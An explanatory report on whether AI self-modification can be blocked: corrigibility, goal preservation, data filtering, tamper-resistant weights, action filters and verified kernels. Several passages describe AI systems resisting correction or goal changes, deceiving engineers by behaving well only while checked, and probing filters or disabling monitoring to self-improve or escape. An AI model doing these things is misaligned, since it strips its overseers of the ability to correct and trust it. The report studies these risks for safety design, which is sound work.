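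These figures describe worst cases. Tětek and colleagues constructed agents that come close to the limit but do not predict that typical agents will. They also assumed that the agent can modify itself without restriction and that nobody corrects it. Experiments are needed to measure how far real agents drift when they modify themselves. The software company could limit the damage by comparing its coding agent each week with a saved copy of the original.

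### Penalising self-modification

Designers could also make the agent lose points whenever it modifies itself. This is a numerical version of Omohundro's "revulsion". Everitt and colleagues left such a penalty out of their model, partly because some modifications are useful, and it may be hard to write a utility function that permits only those.

A penalty for self-modification would not stop the hedonistic chess player, because the agent scores the rewrite with its new utility function, which contains no penalty. The ignorant agent is indifferent between modifying itself and not, so even a tiny penalty would make it prefer not to. But the penalty can only deter an agent that recognises that an action would modify it, and a rover that drives into a rock by accident does not.

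The realistic agent already avoids harmful changes, so it needs a penalty only to keep it from improving itself. A modification that raised its reward at chess from 0.6 to 0.7 a step would raise its total from 6 to 7, so a one-time penalty would have to exceed 1 to deter it. For an improvement to 0.9 a step, the penalty would have to exceed 3. Designers who don't know how large the possible gains are can't work out how large the penalty must be. If they choose an enormous one to be sure, the agent will prioritize avoiding anything that might count as self-modification over doing its job.

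Wording the penalty is as hard as setting its size, because designers must choose between a narrow and a broad definition, as they do with a ban. *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes a similar difficulty with penalties for side effects. Designers often measure side effects by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent may then avoid its task, or finish it and undo the benefits so that the world ends up as it would have been. A broad penalty on self-modification also needs such a comparison, since almost everything a useful agent does affects what it does next.

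The designers also have to decide whose changes to the agent to penalize. If the agent loses points whenever anyone changes it, it has a reason to block its developer's updates. If it loses points only for changes that it causes, someone has to judge whether persuading an engineer to make a change counts as causing it.

### Agents that resist correction

A realistic agent has a reason to block some updates even without a penalty. Suppose the software company tells its coding agent to close as many bug reports as possible, and an engineer discovers that the agent closes reports without fixing anything. She wants to replace the goal with "make the program work". An agent with the new goal would close fewer reports, which is worse by the old goal, so the current agent has a reason to prevent the change.

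Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) note in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that if people incorrectly specify an AI system's goal, the system could have an incentive to deceive or manipulate them so that they don't change it. The coding agent, for example, could fix bugs properly for as long as the engineer is checking its work.

Goal preservation can even cause self-modification. Some designers want an AI to learn its goals from people over time, because they don't trust themselves to write the goals down. Everitt and colleagues expect that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns would want to modify itself to stop learning. It might also remove any routine that makes it try random actions, because these usually lower its expected score.

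A goal-preserving agent is therefore safe only if its goal was right from the start, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that safety against self-modification is little consolation otherwise. Designers want an agent that leaves its own goals alone but lets authorised people change them. Researchers call a system that accepts such changes corrigible. According to Tětek and colleagues, the problem of building a powerful AI that is reliably corrigible is far from solved.

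*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats corrigibility and goal preservation as two forms of trust. By its definition, one agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify the other given the chance. A corrigible AI trusts the people in charge of it and doesn't interfere when they try to change it or switch it off. An AI that preserves its goals trusts its own later versions, but it doesn't necessarily trust the people in charge of it.

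### Trusting a successor's proofs

Trust also matters when a system builds a successor. Much of the early theory concerned agents that act only on proof, and such agents have difficulty trusting even exact copies of themselves.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that may take a certain action once it has proved a statement A. To save time, it builds an assistant that looks for a proof using the same rules. When the assistant reports that it has found one, the machine can conclude that the rules prove A, but it still can't act because it hasn't established A. To infer A, it would also need the premise that whatever the rules prove is true.

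Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, blocks this step. Let □A stand for "the rules prove A". For any consistent set of rules that includes basic arithmetic,

if the rules prove □A → A, then they already prove A.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can prove □A → A (if A is provable, then A is true) only when it can already prove A. For example, if A is an absurdity such as 0 = 1, then □A → A means that the rules never lead to a contradiction, and Gödel had already shown that consistent rules of this kind can't prove their own consistency. The machine therefore has to get the assistant's proof and check it line by line.

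A system can check one proof that way, but it can't check every proof its successor will ever act on. *Working through a small tiling result* shows the problem in a toy example. A program counts as good if it takes a chocolate and accepts only good successors. The program can't prove by its own rules that it is good, so it would reject an exact copy of itself. Theorists call this the Löbian obstacle.

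Weaver considers a simple fix in which the machine may also act when it has proved □A. This solves the problem of the assistant but leaves others. For example, the machine may prove that it can prove each case of a general rule and still be unable to conclude that the rule holds. Weaver's own solution uses a weaker notion than truth. His systems can prove that all their theorems are "assertible", meaning that someone would be fully justified in asserting them, but cannot infer that whatever is assertible is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief face the same obstacle, and offers two that avoid it.

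Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues build on this in proofs they call sketches. They study agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance, which is called updateless decision theory. If the world rewards agents only for what they do, not how they think, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, at least when it chooses its whole policy at once.

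Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one choice has no later decisions to trust. They also prove a version in which the agent chooses one action at a time, but they assume that these separate choices fit together well.

The Löbian obstacle would be a barrier only to an agent that, like the Gödel machine, needs a proof before it acts. Language-model agents act without proofs, so the obstacle mainly affects designers who want a guarantee that a system's safety will carry over to its successors.

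### Salib's cautious AI

An AI that can't get such a guarantee might decide against building a successor. Salib argues that most AI systems capable of improving themselves would make this choice. The AI he describes is like the realistic agent, except that it can't foresee all the effects of its modifications.

He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and considers building a better version of itself. If its goal is to maximise the number of clips it makes itself, and it copies that goal into the new version, the new version will try to maximise only its own clips and will compete with the original for metal.

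The two versions could instead share a single goal, even the same stored copy of it. But an AI may learn to value something that only accompanied the goal in training. In one experiment Salib cites, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys. There were always more chests than keys in training, so it learned to collect every key. Given twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key.

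In the same way, the first paper clip maker may have learned to value bending metal, while the better version discovers that casting is faster and learns to value that. The first AI would consider this improvement a dangerous failure. It also can't copy its learned goals into the new version, because they are spread over billions of weights that it can't interpret.

Salib then argues that AI systems will probably recognise this danger before they can improve themselves. Most people can follow the argument that a more capable AI could be dangerous, but far fewer can advance machine learning. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its maker intends. If AI systems acquire these abilities in the same order, they will not want to improve themselves until they solve alignment. He therefore predicted in 2024 that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least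 if the decision were up to the AI systems.

The strength of this fear depends on the odds. Suppose an AI expects a total value of 6 if it stays as it is, 9 from a better version with the same goals, and 0 from a better version with different goals. It should improve itself if the chance of keeping its goals is above 6/9, or two thirds. If it expects its developer to replace it soon, so that staying as it is would bring only 2, a chance above 2/9, or about 22 per cent, is enough. Salib himself notes that people are likely to stop running obsolete models, so a real AI might often be in this second position.

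Some improvements also carry little risk to the AI's goals. Salib accepts this for better hardware, though he thinks very large gains in speed might produce new goals. He also thinks people would have a good chance of noticing a project as big as a chip factory. Many scaffold changes seem even safer. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself a routine that shortened long outputs, which did not endanger any goals it might have had. A cautious AI could also change itself in small steps and keep a backup of each version. This would protect it only against errors it noticed in time, because a version with different goals would have no reason to restore the backup.

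Even if Salib is right, the fear might restrain the wrong systems. An AI that learned how to pass on its goals would no longer have a reason to avoid improving itself, whatever those goals were. Simple goals are probably easier to pass on than complicated ones, so an AI whose only goal was to make paper clips could start improving itself sooner than one with a detailed concern for human welfare.

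The argument also does not change what developers want. Salib excludes systems that people use as tools to improve AI and warns that these are a serious danger in their own right. In the scaffold experiments, researchers asked agents to rewrite themselves, and the agents did. A barrier that relies on an AI's fear of its successor would not stop an engineer who wants that successor and has an obedient agent to write the training code.

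### Whisky, gold and language models

*AI Safety Gridworlds* also includes "whisky and gold", an early test of how a learning system deals with changes to itself. The agent moves around a small grid and earns 50 points for reaching the gold, which ends the round. On the way, it can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points, but this raises its share of random moves to 90 per cent, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. The agent is meant to learn to walk around the flask.

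Whether an agent learns this depends on how it estimates the value of a move. Q-learning, a standard method, assumes that the agent will make the best possible moves afterwards. The best plan after drinking is still to walk straight to the gold, so Q-learning counts the whisky as 5 extra points. Another method, Sarsa, learns from the moves the agent actually makes, including the random ones, so it learns that drinking the whisky loses more points than it gains. Q-learning makes much the same mistake as the ignorant agent, and Sarsa is closer to the realistic one.

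In 2026, Çağatan and Zhao tested four language models in the environment. They described only the grid, the agent and the available moves, to keep the models from recognising the test and imitating safe behaviour. All four models nearly solved it, with average scores from 43.8 to 47.9. Çağatan and Zhao put the maximum at roughly 45, though GPT-5-mini's average was higher. The scores alone don't show whether the models always avoided the whisky, or why.

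*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) calls the whisky an "item" worth 5 points, which removes one possible clue. The description doesn't mention random moves, so the agent has to discover the effect from experience.

Whisky makes the agent clumsy but doesn't change its goal, so the test has little bearing on Theorem 16. An engineer could run a more relevant test by giving the coding agent a bug that is too hard for it and an editable file that defines when a bug counts as fixed, then seeing whether the agent weakens the definition. To test how the agent responds to correction, she could announce that she is about to make the definition stricter and see whether the agent interferes.

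She would also have to find out why the agent behaved as it did. Çağatan and Zhao ran another environment from the same collection, in which one tile can shut the agent down and the agent earns a good safety score if it doesn't resist. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for something to collect. When the tile shut it down, it concluded that it had picked the item up.

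## Leaving out skills and making weights resist retraining

A developer who can't be sure what an AI system wants could try to ensure that it doesn't know how to improve itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this approach "stunting" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, he thought the right amount of stunting would be hard to find, because the AI has to be capable enough to be useful but not capable enough to improve itself beyond its makers' control. The developer could also restrict the AI's information, but a strong AI may infer a lot from very little.

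### A taboo on programming

In the discussion below the guide, a commenter proposed a list of taboo subjects for an AI, including weapons, genetics, chip design and "structured programming languages". A separate, simpler program would censor everything the AI read, so that it never saw any code, and would interrupt any of its thoughts that came too close to a taboo. The commenter expected such an AI to make an excellent service robot, and to need weeks to learn hacking if it escaped.

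Another participant doubted that anyone could remove programming skill alone, because understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence. They added that even without access to its own code, the AI could build a stronger intelligence in its memory. The proposer answered that the censoring program would delete any code that appeared there, but accepted that the AI might invent its own programming language, and the censor would then have to recognise code written in it.

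Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, came close to testing the proposal, though for other reasons. They trained language models, the largest with 13 billion weights, only on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers to program. They then showed such models a few Python functions and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem.

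The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text. They solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. For instance, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, a model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Results improved slowly but steadily as the models got larger, so a much larger model might solve more problems with the same few examples.

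The experiment also showed how hard it is to keep knowledge out of a model. Levine and colleagues had built a filter to remove later text, but the 13-billion-weight model had still learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations.

### Filtering the training data

A developer who filters training data decides what the model shouldn't learn, uses a program to find text about it, and trains the model on the rest. The filtering has to happen before training because removing knowledge from a finished model is very hard.

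In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data. They first had a language model compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. They kept any training document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92 per cent of them. A small classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, could then check the rest and reject only the relevant ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. These made up 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training, and many were harmless.

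O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering, on 550 billion tokens each. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation. To measure what the models knew, the researchers used biology questions that experts consider related to weapons but harmless in themselves. They had to discard many questions that models could answer without knowing the subject. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing. On the version where such shortcuts helped least, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects, though their models were weaker than other open models of similar size, and standard tests could miss subtler damage.

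They then tried to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods. That is only about one part in 1,800 of the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the data to be the main obstacle, because the documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to prepare.

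Filtering did not stop the models from using facts in the prompt. When the researchers supplied a summary of a scientific paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Another method, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this until the model was fine-tuned. None of the defences worked against fine-tuning combined with a text that contained the answer.

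Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise facts come from a small part of the training text, while tendencies don't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, a developer can't remove an inclination to self-modify by deleting every text about self-modifying machines.

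A filter can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) did in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for a dangerous skill, while preserving knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the training program ignored the model's errors on those tokens, and in another it also replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

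With replacement, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did so badly on medical text that an unfiltered model could match it using 1/7,000 of the computation. For filtering by document, the figure was about 1/30. The model trained with replacement scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost only a little knowledge of biology. Retraining it in medicine took 13 times as much text as retraining a model that had learned medicine and then had that knowledge removed by an established method. However, larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original computation.

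Medicine has a large vocabulary of its own, which helps a classifier. Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary programming. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to filter hacking out of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. As The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes, the company removed hacking material from the text used in a middle stage of training and from the tasks the model later practised on, but kept general coding.

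The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model scored 81.0 per cent on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5 per cent. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model could still do most of the test and did better than its predecessor. Much of the ability probably came from the general coding skill that Moonshot wanted to keep, although a stricter filter might have removed more.

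### Training weights to resist fine-tuning

Developers have also tried to protect finished models from retraining, mainly because anyone can download an open-weight model. A company may train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can often undo that training with a few steps of fine-tuning.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a model against simulated attacks. Their method, called TAR, starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the training program makes temporary copies and fine-tunes them for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would. It measures how much of the forbidden knowledge the copies have recovered, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attacks would recover less. Writing θ for the original weights and A(θ) for the weights after an attack, the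 program tries to minimise

a × R(A(θ)) + b × U(θ)

Here R is high when the attack succeeds, U is high when the model loses useful abilities, and a and b set the balance between the two.

The choice of R mattered a great deal. When the researchers rewarded large errors after an attack, the model learned to make enormous errors during the first few steps of fine-tuning and then recovered. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread its predictions over many possible next tokens.

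The researchers applied TAR to a Llama model with 8 billion weights and tested it with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Without a defence, the model answered 70.5 per cent of the questions on biological weapons correctly. With TAR, it averaged 35.2 per cent after the attacks, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For chemical weapons and hacking, the averages were 27.1 and 28.6 per cent. But TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average, and it was less effective against some attacks, particularly those that trained only an adapter.

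Later tests by outside researchers were less favourable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. One reason is that an attacker can vary the data, step size and method, and a defence that stops one combination may fail against another.

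Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, searched for such combinations systematically by testing 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, one of them TAR. For each model and each of nine kinds of attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful one that reduced the model's general ability by no more than 10 per cent. For every model, at least one attack raised the score for harmful answers above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. These tests concerned refusals, so they don't contradict the results for models that never learned the dangerous knowledge. Filtering is better supported for now, though it doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues mention one attempt that had little effect on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

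### When the model does the retraining

In all these experiments, researchers chose the data, wrote the training code and ran it, and the model never tried to change itself. Some of the results should also apply to a model that does try, because a given training run has the same effect on the weights whoever starts it. If the coding agent obtained a copy of a filtered model and 300 million tokens of biology text, it would have as much trouble as O'Brien and colleagues did.

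But these methods resist only the relearning of knowledge that the developer chose to block. Unlike physical write protection, they don't stop the weights from changing. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the training changed the weights without adding the blocked knowledge. An agent could likewise train itself to stop running the billing tests, and a defence against relearning virology wouldn't interfere.

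To prevent self-improvement, the obvious knowledge to block is how to train and improve AI systems. An agent without this knowledge would have difficulty planning the training run that could restore it. Blocking knowledge of biology doesn't have this advantage, because the person who retrains the model already knows how to train one.

The agent could get around this by reading a manual or following a ready-made training script, as a person with little understanding of the mathematics can. A shortage of data might stop someone from restoring a model's knowledge of weapons, but textbooks, research papers and working code for training language models are all free online. The developer would have to restrict what the agent reads as well as its training data, which would be awkward for an agent that routinely looks up documentation.

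### What AI research shares with ordinary programming

Most of the work of improving an AI system uses skills that the software company is paying for anyway.

| Step in improving an AI system | Skills it takes | Where the coding agent uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out why an agent failed | Reading logs, debugging | Nearly every bug report |
| Changing the scaffold | Ordinary programming | Every change to the billing program |
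| Checking whether the change helped | Statistics, designing experiments | Comparing the speed of two versions |
| Writing training code | Programming, calculus, linear algebra | The model that flags suspicious invoices |
| Planning a very large training run | Experience of what works at that size | Almost nowhere |

A filter could probably remove the knowledge in the last row without harming the billing program. But the Darwin Gödel Machine needed only the knowledge in the first three rows. Its agents improved themselves by adding a better editing tool and making several attempts at each task, changes that any competent programmer could make without knowing about neural networks. To prevent that kind of self-improvement by removing knowledge, the developer would have to remove programming itself, which would leave the company without a coding agent.

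Leaving out the skill of changing weights is more promising. A developer could adapt Rathi and Radford's method by marking text about training neural networks for removal and keeping the rest of programming and statistics. They removed medical knowledge while keeping most of biology, which is some reason for optimism.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because a model can't work out a drug's side effects by reasoning, but it can often find a good training setting by trying several and comparing the results. A filtered agent with enough computing power might therefore rediscover much of what the filter removed. Small amounts of text that the filter misses could also matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. Advice on training neural networks is similarly scattered through programming forums and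 the comments in other people's code.

The closest evidence on closely related skills comes from Moonshot, and it isn't encouraging. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate harmful abilities from closely intertwined useful ones, such as attacking computer systems from defending them. AI research and programming look at least as hard to separate.

A developer could measure the overlap by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes text on machine learning, then testing both on fixing ordinary bugs and on improving training methods (as in AI4AI-Bench). If the filtered model did much worse at improving training methods but about as well at fixing bugs, the skills would be separable enough for a barrier. Both models should also be able to search the web during the test, since the barrier would offer little protection if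 a model could look up what was filtered out.

### Systems that don't need to program

Stunting is more practical for systems with narrower jobs. The software company might also have a model that answers customers' billing questions. This model doesn't need to write code, so its developer could filter out both programming and machine learning without having to find the boundary between them.

The pre-1931 models give a rough idea of how much this would weaken a model. Levine and colleagues found that the 13-billion-weight model and its twin trained on web text did about equally well on basic tests of language and numbers. The pre-1931 model did worse on tests of knowledge, but about half the difference disappeared when they left out questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered. The researchers blame part of the rest on badly scanned books. A model that lacked only code and machine learning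 should lose much less ability, at least at this size.

The service robot in the 2014 proposal was a narrow system in the same sense. Its proposer expected to shorten the list of taboos later, as tests showed that the robot was safe. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a more flexible arrangement for models that stay on a company's own servers. The model would lack the dangerous knowledge, and the company would let it consult a database on the subject only when working for trusted users.

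To apply this to self-improvement, an AI developer would leave machine learning out of one model's training data and give reference material on the subject only to agents with approved research tasks. The software company's agent would use the same model without the reference material. A developer that wants its agents to do AI research would find this attractive only if a model that has to look everything up can do the job nearly as well as one that learned the subject in training. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models, but they point out that human experts find answers in their own field more effectively than other people do.

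## Comparing the effort with that of building the system

Under the narrow definition, which covers only the stored weights and the inference code, the barrier takes far less work to build than the system. Building a large model takes a big team months and a great deal of computing power, while a few engineers can lock the finished file with existing tools. The gap narrows as the definition gets broader. The answer also depends on whether "harder" refers to the work of building the barrier, the difficulty of being sure it holds, or the useful activity it blocks.

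| What the barrier has to stop | Work, compared with building the system | Certainty that it holds | Useful activity it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to weights and inference code (narrow) | A small fraction | High, if the locked part is small and somebody checks the settings | Almost none for the software company |
| Also changes to instructions, memory, tools and permissions (middle) | Little to set up, but the reviewing never ends | Moderate, because it depends on the reviewers | Some |
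| Also successors and other lasting influence (broad) | Little for a crude barrier, perhaps as much as the system for a precise one | Low for a precise barrier | Nearly everything for a crude one |

### Why the barrier might be easier

Most software never rewrites itself. A payroll program calculates taxes the same way until somebody installs a new version, and this took no special effort from its programmers. Changing a language model's weights requires training code, data, fast processors and permission to replace the weights file. The developer can prevent a model from changing its own weights by keeping any one of these out of the model's reach.

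Locking a file also doesn't require a theory of intelligence. The kernel blocks an unauthorised write whether it comes from a faulty script or a brilliant plan. The lock doesn't need to get more complicated as the model becomes more capable, unless the lock has a flaw that only a more capable model would find. Filtering the training data also takes few resources, but encryption would still make a model far too slow to use.

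Preventing an AI system from changing its own weights now looks unlikely to cripple it, although some participants in the early debate expected a general AI to need self-modification to think at all. In 2026, dozens of agents running on one of Anthropic's Claude models wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, apparently without any change to the model's weights.

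The same project shows how much work a broader ban could add. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded on a platform that kept a shared record of theorem statements, which they used to decide what to prove next. On a strict reading of the middle definition, a person would have to approve each entry in such a record. The agents proved 30,300 theorems, so at one minute each the approvals would take 505 hours, or about 63 working days. A more lenient rule could exempt mathematical statements, but somebody would then have to check that nothing else got into the record.

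### Why it might be harder

Engineers need only one working method to build an AI system, but a complete barrier requires them to close every route to self-modification, since the system could use any route they missed. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) counts around 30 kinds of improvement across hardware, learning, code and goals. For a deliberately conservative estimate, he assumes that each kind doubles the system's power and that the gains multiply, which would increase its power by a factor of 2 to the power of 30, or more than a billion.

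By that arithmetic, a barrier that closed 25 of the 30 routes would leave a 32-fold gain instead of a billion-fold one, so an incomplete barrier can still be very useful. It is much less useful if one open route lets the system reopen the others. An agent that can only shorten its own logs gains little, but one that obtains an administrator's password may be able to undo every other restriction. Turchin's figure of a doubling per route is a guess, and he doesn't offer the total as a meaningful prediction.

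A capable system would also search for the gap, so a designer has to plan for the sequence of actions that works best against the barrier. A designer with less time or imagination than the system may never think of that sequence. Engineers who design a bridge, by contrast, can plan for the strongest wind they expect, because wind doesn't search for weak points in the bridge.

Builders of AI systems can also learn from failure. If the loss stays high during a training run, they can change a setting and try again. The designers of a barrier against a very capable system may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because the system could use a single failure to switch off the monitoring or copy itself elsewhere.

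This argument is much weaker for the agents in use today. When an agent adds an unapproved tool to its scaffold, the software company can restore yesterday's version and close the gap. Developers can practise on such agents for years, but they can't be sure that a barrier that stopped hundreds of weaker agents will stop the first one that is much better at finding gaps.

### Recognising an improvement

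An ideal barrier would stop every action that makes the system more capable and permit everything else. That would require predicting which actions have this effect, and doing so may take as much understanding as building the system.

Yampolskiy points out that hardly any change is purely an improvement, because a gain in one area usually brings a loss in another. He asks how anyone would compare two programs if one is better at chess and the other at poker. Even within chess, small improvements are hard to detect. Turchin cites a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1 per cent improvement takes more than 10,000 games. Leaving draws aside, a score of 5,050 to 4,950 is only one standard deviation from an even result, and an unimproved program would do at least that well about one time in six. Reaching two standard deviations would take about 40,000 games, which is more than a filter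 could run before every edit.

A perfect filter of this kind would also be dangerous, because anyone who had it could test thousands of random changes to an AI system and keep the ones it blocked, which would be the improvements. The developer would have built most of a self-improvement system while building the barrier.

The system also has trouble telling which changes help, which limits how fast it can improve itself. But it can try a change, measure the result and discard the failures, as Weco's search did. A filter would have to identify the improvements in advance.

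None of this applies to a barrier that ignores whether a change is an improvement. An engineer can tell that a script would start a training run, and block it, without knowing whether the run would produce a better model. Such a barrier takes little understanding to build, but it also blocks the training of the invoice model and may leave some of Omohundro's workarounds open. Designers can make a rule more precise to allow useful work, or broader to catch more workarounds, but doing both at once is difficult.

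### A filter that is right 99 times out of 100

Suppose the software company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and 20 of these are forbidden under the company's definition. A filter that checks each action beforehand misses 1 per cent of the forbidden actions and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the others.

| | Actions per day | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 20 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
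| Permitted | 9,980 | 99.8 | 9,880.2 |

The filter blocks about 120 actions a day, about 100 of them harmless, and lets through 0.2 bad ones a day, or 73 a year. If an engineer spends three minutes reviewing each blocked action, the review takes about six hours a day.

The filter would have to miss fewer than one in 7,300 bad actions to let through fewer than one a year. The company could make it stricter, but a filter that wrongly stopped 10 per cent of permitted actions would block about 1,000 of them a day.

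These figures hold only if the forbidden actions are accidents. The filter would do worse than its average against a system that searches for a way past it. Even blind guessing has an 18 per cent chance of success within 20 attempts and an even chance within 69. A system that learns from refusals would do better, because each refusal helps it work out what the filter blocks.

The 1 per cent that gets through is also unlikely to be random. It might be mostly one kind of action, such as commands hidden in a test's configuration. An agent that discovered this could use the same trick every time, and nearly all of its 7,300 forbidden actions a year would pass instead of 73. A single success might be enough if it gave the agent permission to edit the filter.

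The company can also react to failed attempts, which the averages don't take into account. If it suspended an agent after five forbidden actions, an agent guessing blindly would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting one through before being suspended. But agents that accidentally break the rules 20 times a day would trigger four suspensions a day, so somebody would have to distinguish accidents from deliberate attempts.

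### What Rice's theorem rules out

A perfect filter for programs in general is mathematically impossible. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever gives the answer 7. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no checker can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property.

A similar argument applies to changing the weights file. Imagine a checker that can take any program and decide correctly whether it will ever change the file. Pick a program Q, and put it inside a larger program with two steps:

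1. Run Q in a simulator that can't touch the weights file.
2. Change the first weight to zero.

The larger program changes the file only if Q finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the second step. The checker would therefore reveal whether Q ever finishes. Q could be any program, including one that looks for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stops when it finds one. In 1936, Turing proved that no program can decide for every program whether it finishes, so the perfect checker can't exist.

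The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. Yampolskiy describes it as making it impossible to test an arbitrarily chosen program for a property such as being very intelligent. Many individual programs are still simple to judge. For example, one that only prints "copy sent" clearly never changes the weights. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but a real computer has so many possible states that checking them all is infeasible.

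A checker can get around the theorem by sometimes answering "can't tell". If the company blocks every program that gets this answer, a sound checker lets no bad program through, and all its mistakes are false alarms. Programmers can write in a style the checker can handle, for example by using only loops with a fixed number of rounds and leaving out commands that write files. Yampolskiy notes that programs people design for a specific purpose avoid the problem with Rice's theorem.

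Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* gives the example of the security controls in Amazon's cloud storage, which use solvers that accept only questions in a simple logical language. This restriction makes the solvers predictable enough to run a billion times a day, with nobody writing a proof by hand.

The coding agent can't do its job in such a restricted language. The company can instead rely on the kernel to block a forbidden write when a script attempts it, without trying to predict what the agent's scripts will do. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out. The kernel must block every forbidden write, however, and researchers have proved for one small kernel that the code meets its specification.

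### Proving a kernel correct

The kernel is seL4, which its developers designed from the start with a proof in mind. The proof shows that the kernel's C code behaves as a mathematical description says it should. According to Heiser (2026), the breadth and depth of seL4's verification is still unrivalled. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, counted the effort:

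| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General tools and methods for the correctness proof | 9 |
| Describing seL4 formally and proving it correct | 11.5 |
| Proving that programs can't change data without permission | 0.6 |
| Proving that programs can't learn each other's secrets | 3.4 |

The correctness proof took more than nine times as much work as the kernel. With the tools already in place, Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years, about three times the work of writing the kernel itself. Testing and early use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144.

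The proof about changing data is the closest to a barrier against self-modification. It took only about a quarter as much work as building the kernel, because the correctness proof already existed. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving the same thing directly about the source code would have taken about ten times as long.

Making certain that a lock worked used to take several times as much effort as building it. Even so, the total was small compared with the effort that goes into a leading AI system. The tasks in the table add up to about 27 person-years, which is ten days of work for a developer with 1,000 technical employees.

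The comparison looks worse for a server's complete software. The kernel and its correctness proof together cost $362 per line of code. At that rate, ten million lines would cost $3.6 billion, and the cost probably grows faster than the number of lines. Engineers therefore try to put everything the lock depends on into a small core and prove only that core correct.

Developers also have to repair the proof whenever the core changes. One person needed two or three days to verify small optimisations that had taken about a day to write. A more awkward change, which affected less than 5 per cent of the code, took the seL4 team about a person-year to re-verify. An AI developer that adjusts its inference software every week would have to keep that software outside the core or find a much faster way to write proofs.

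### How AI changed the price of proof

A less laborious way to produce proofs of this kind appeared in 2026. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts how slow the earlier ones were to produce. A verified compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, took about 3 person-years, and a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, an important result about symmetry, took six years.

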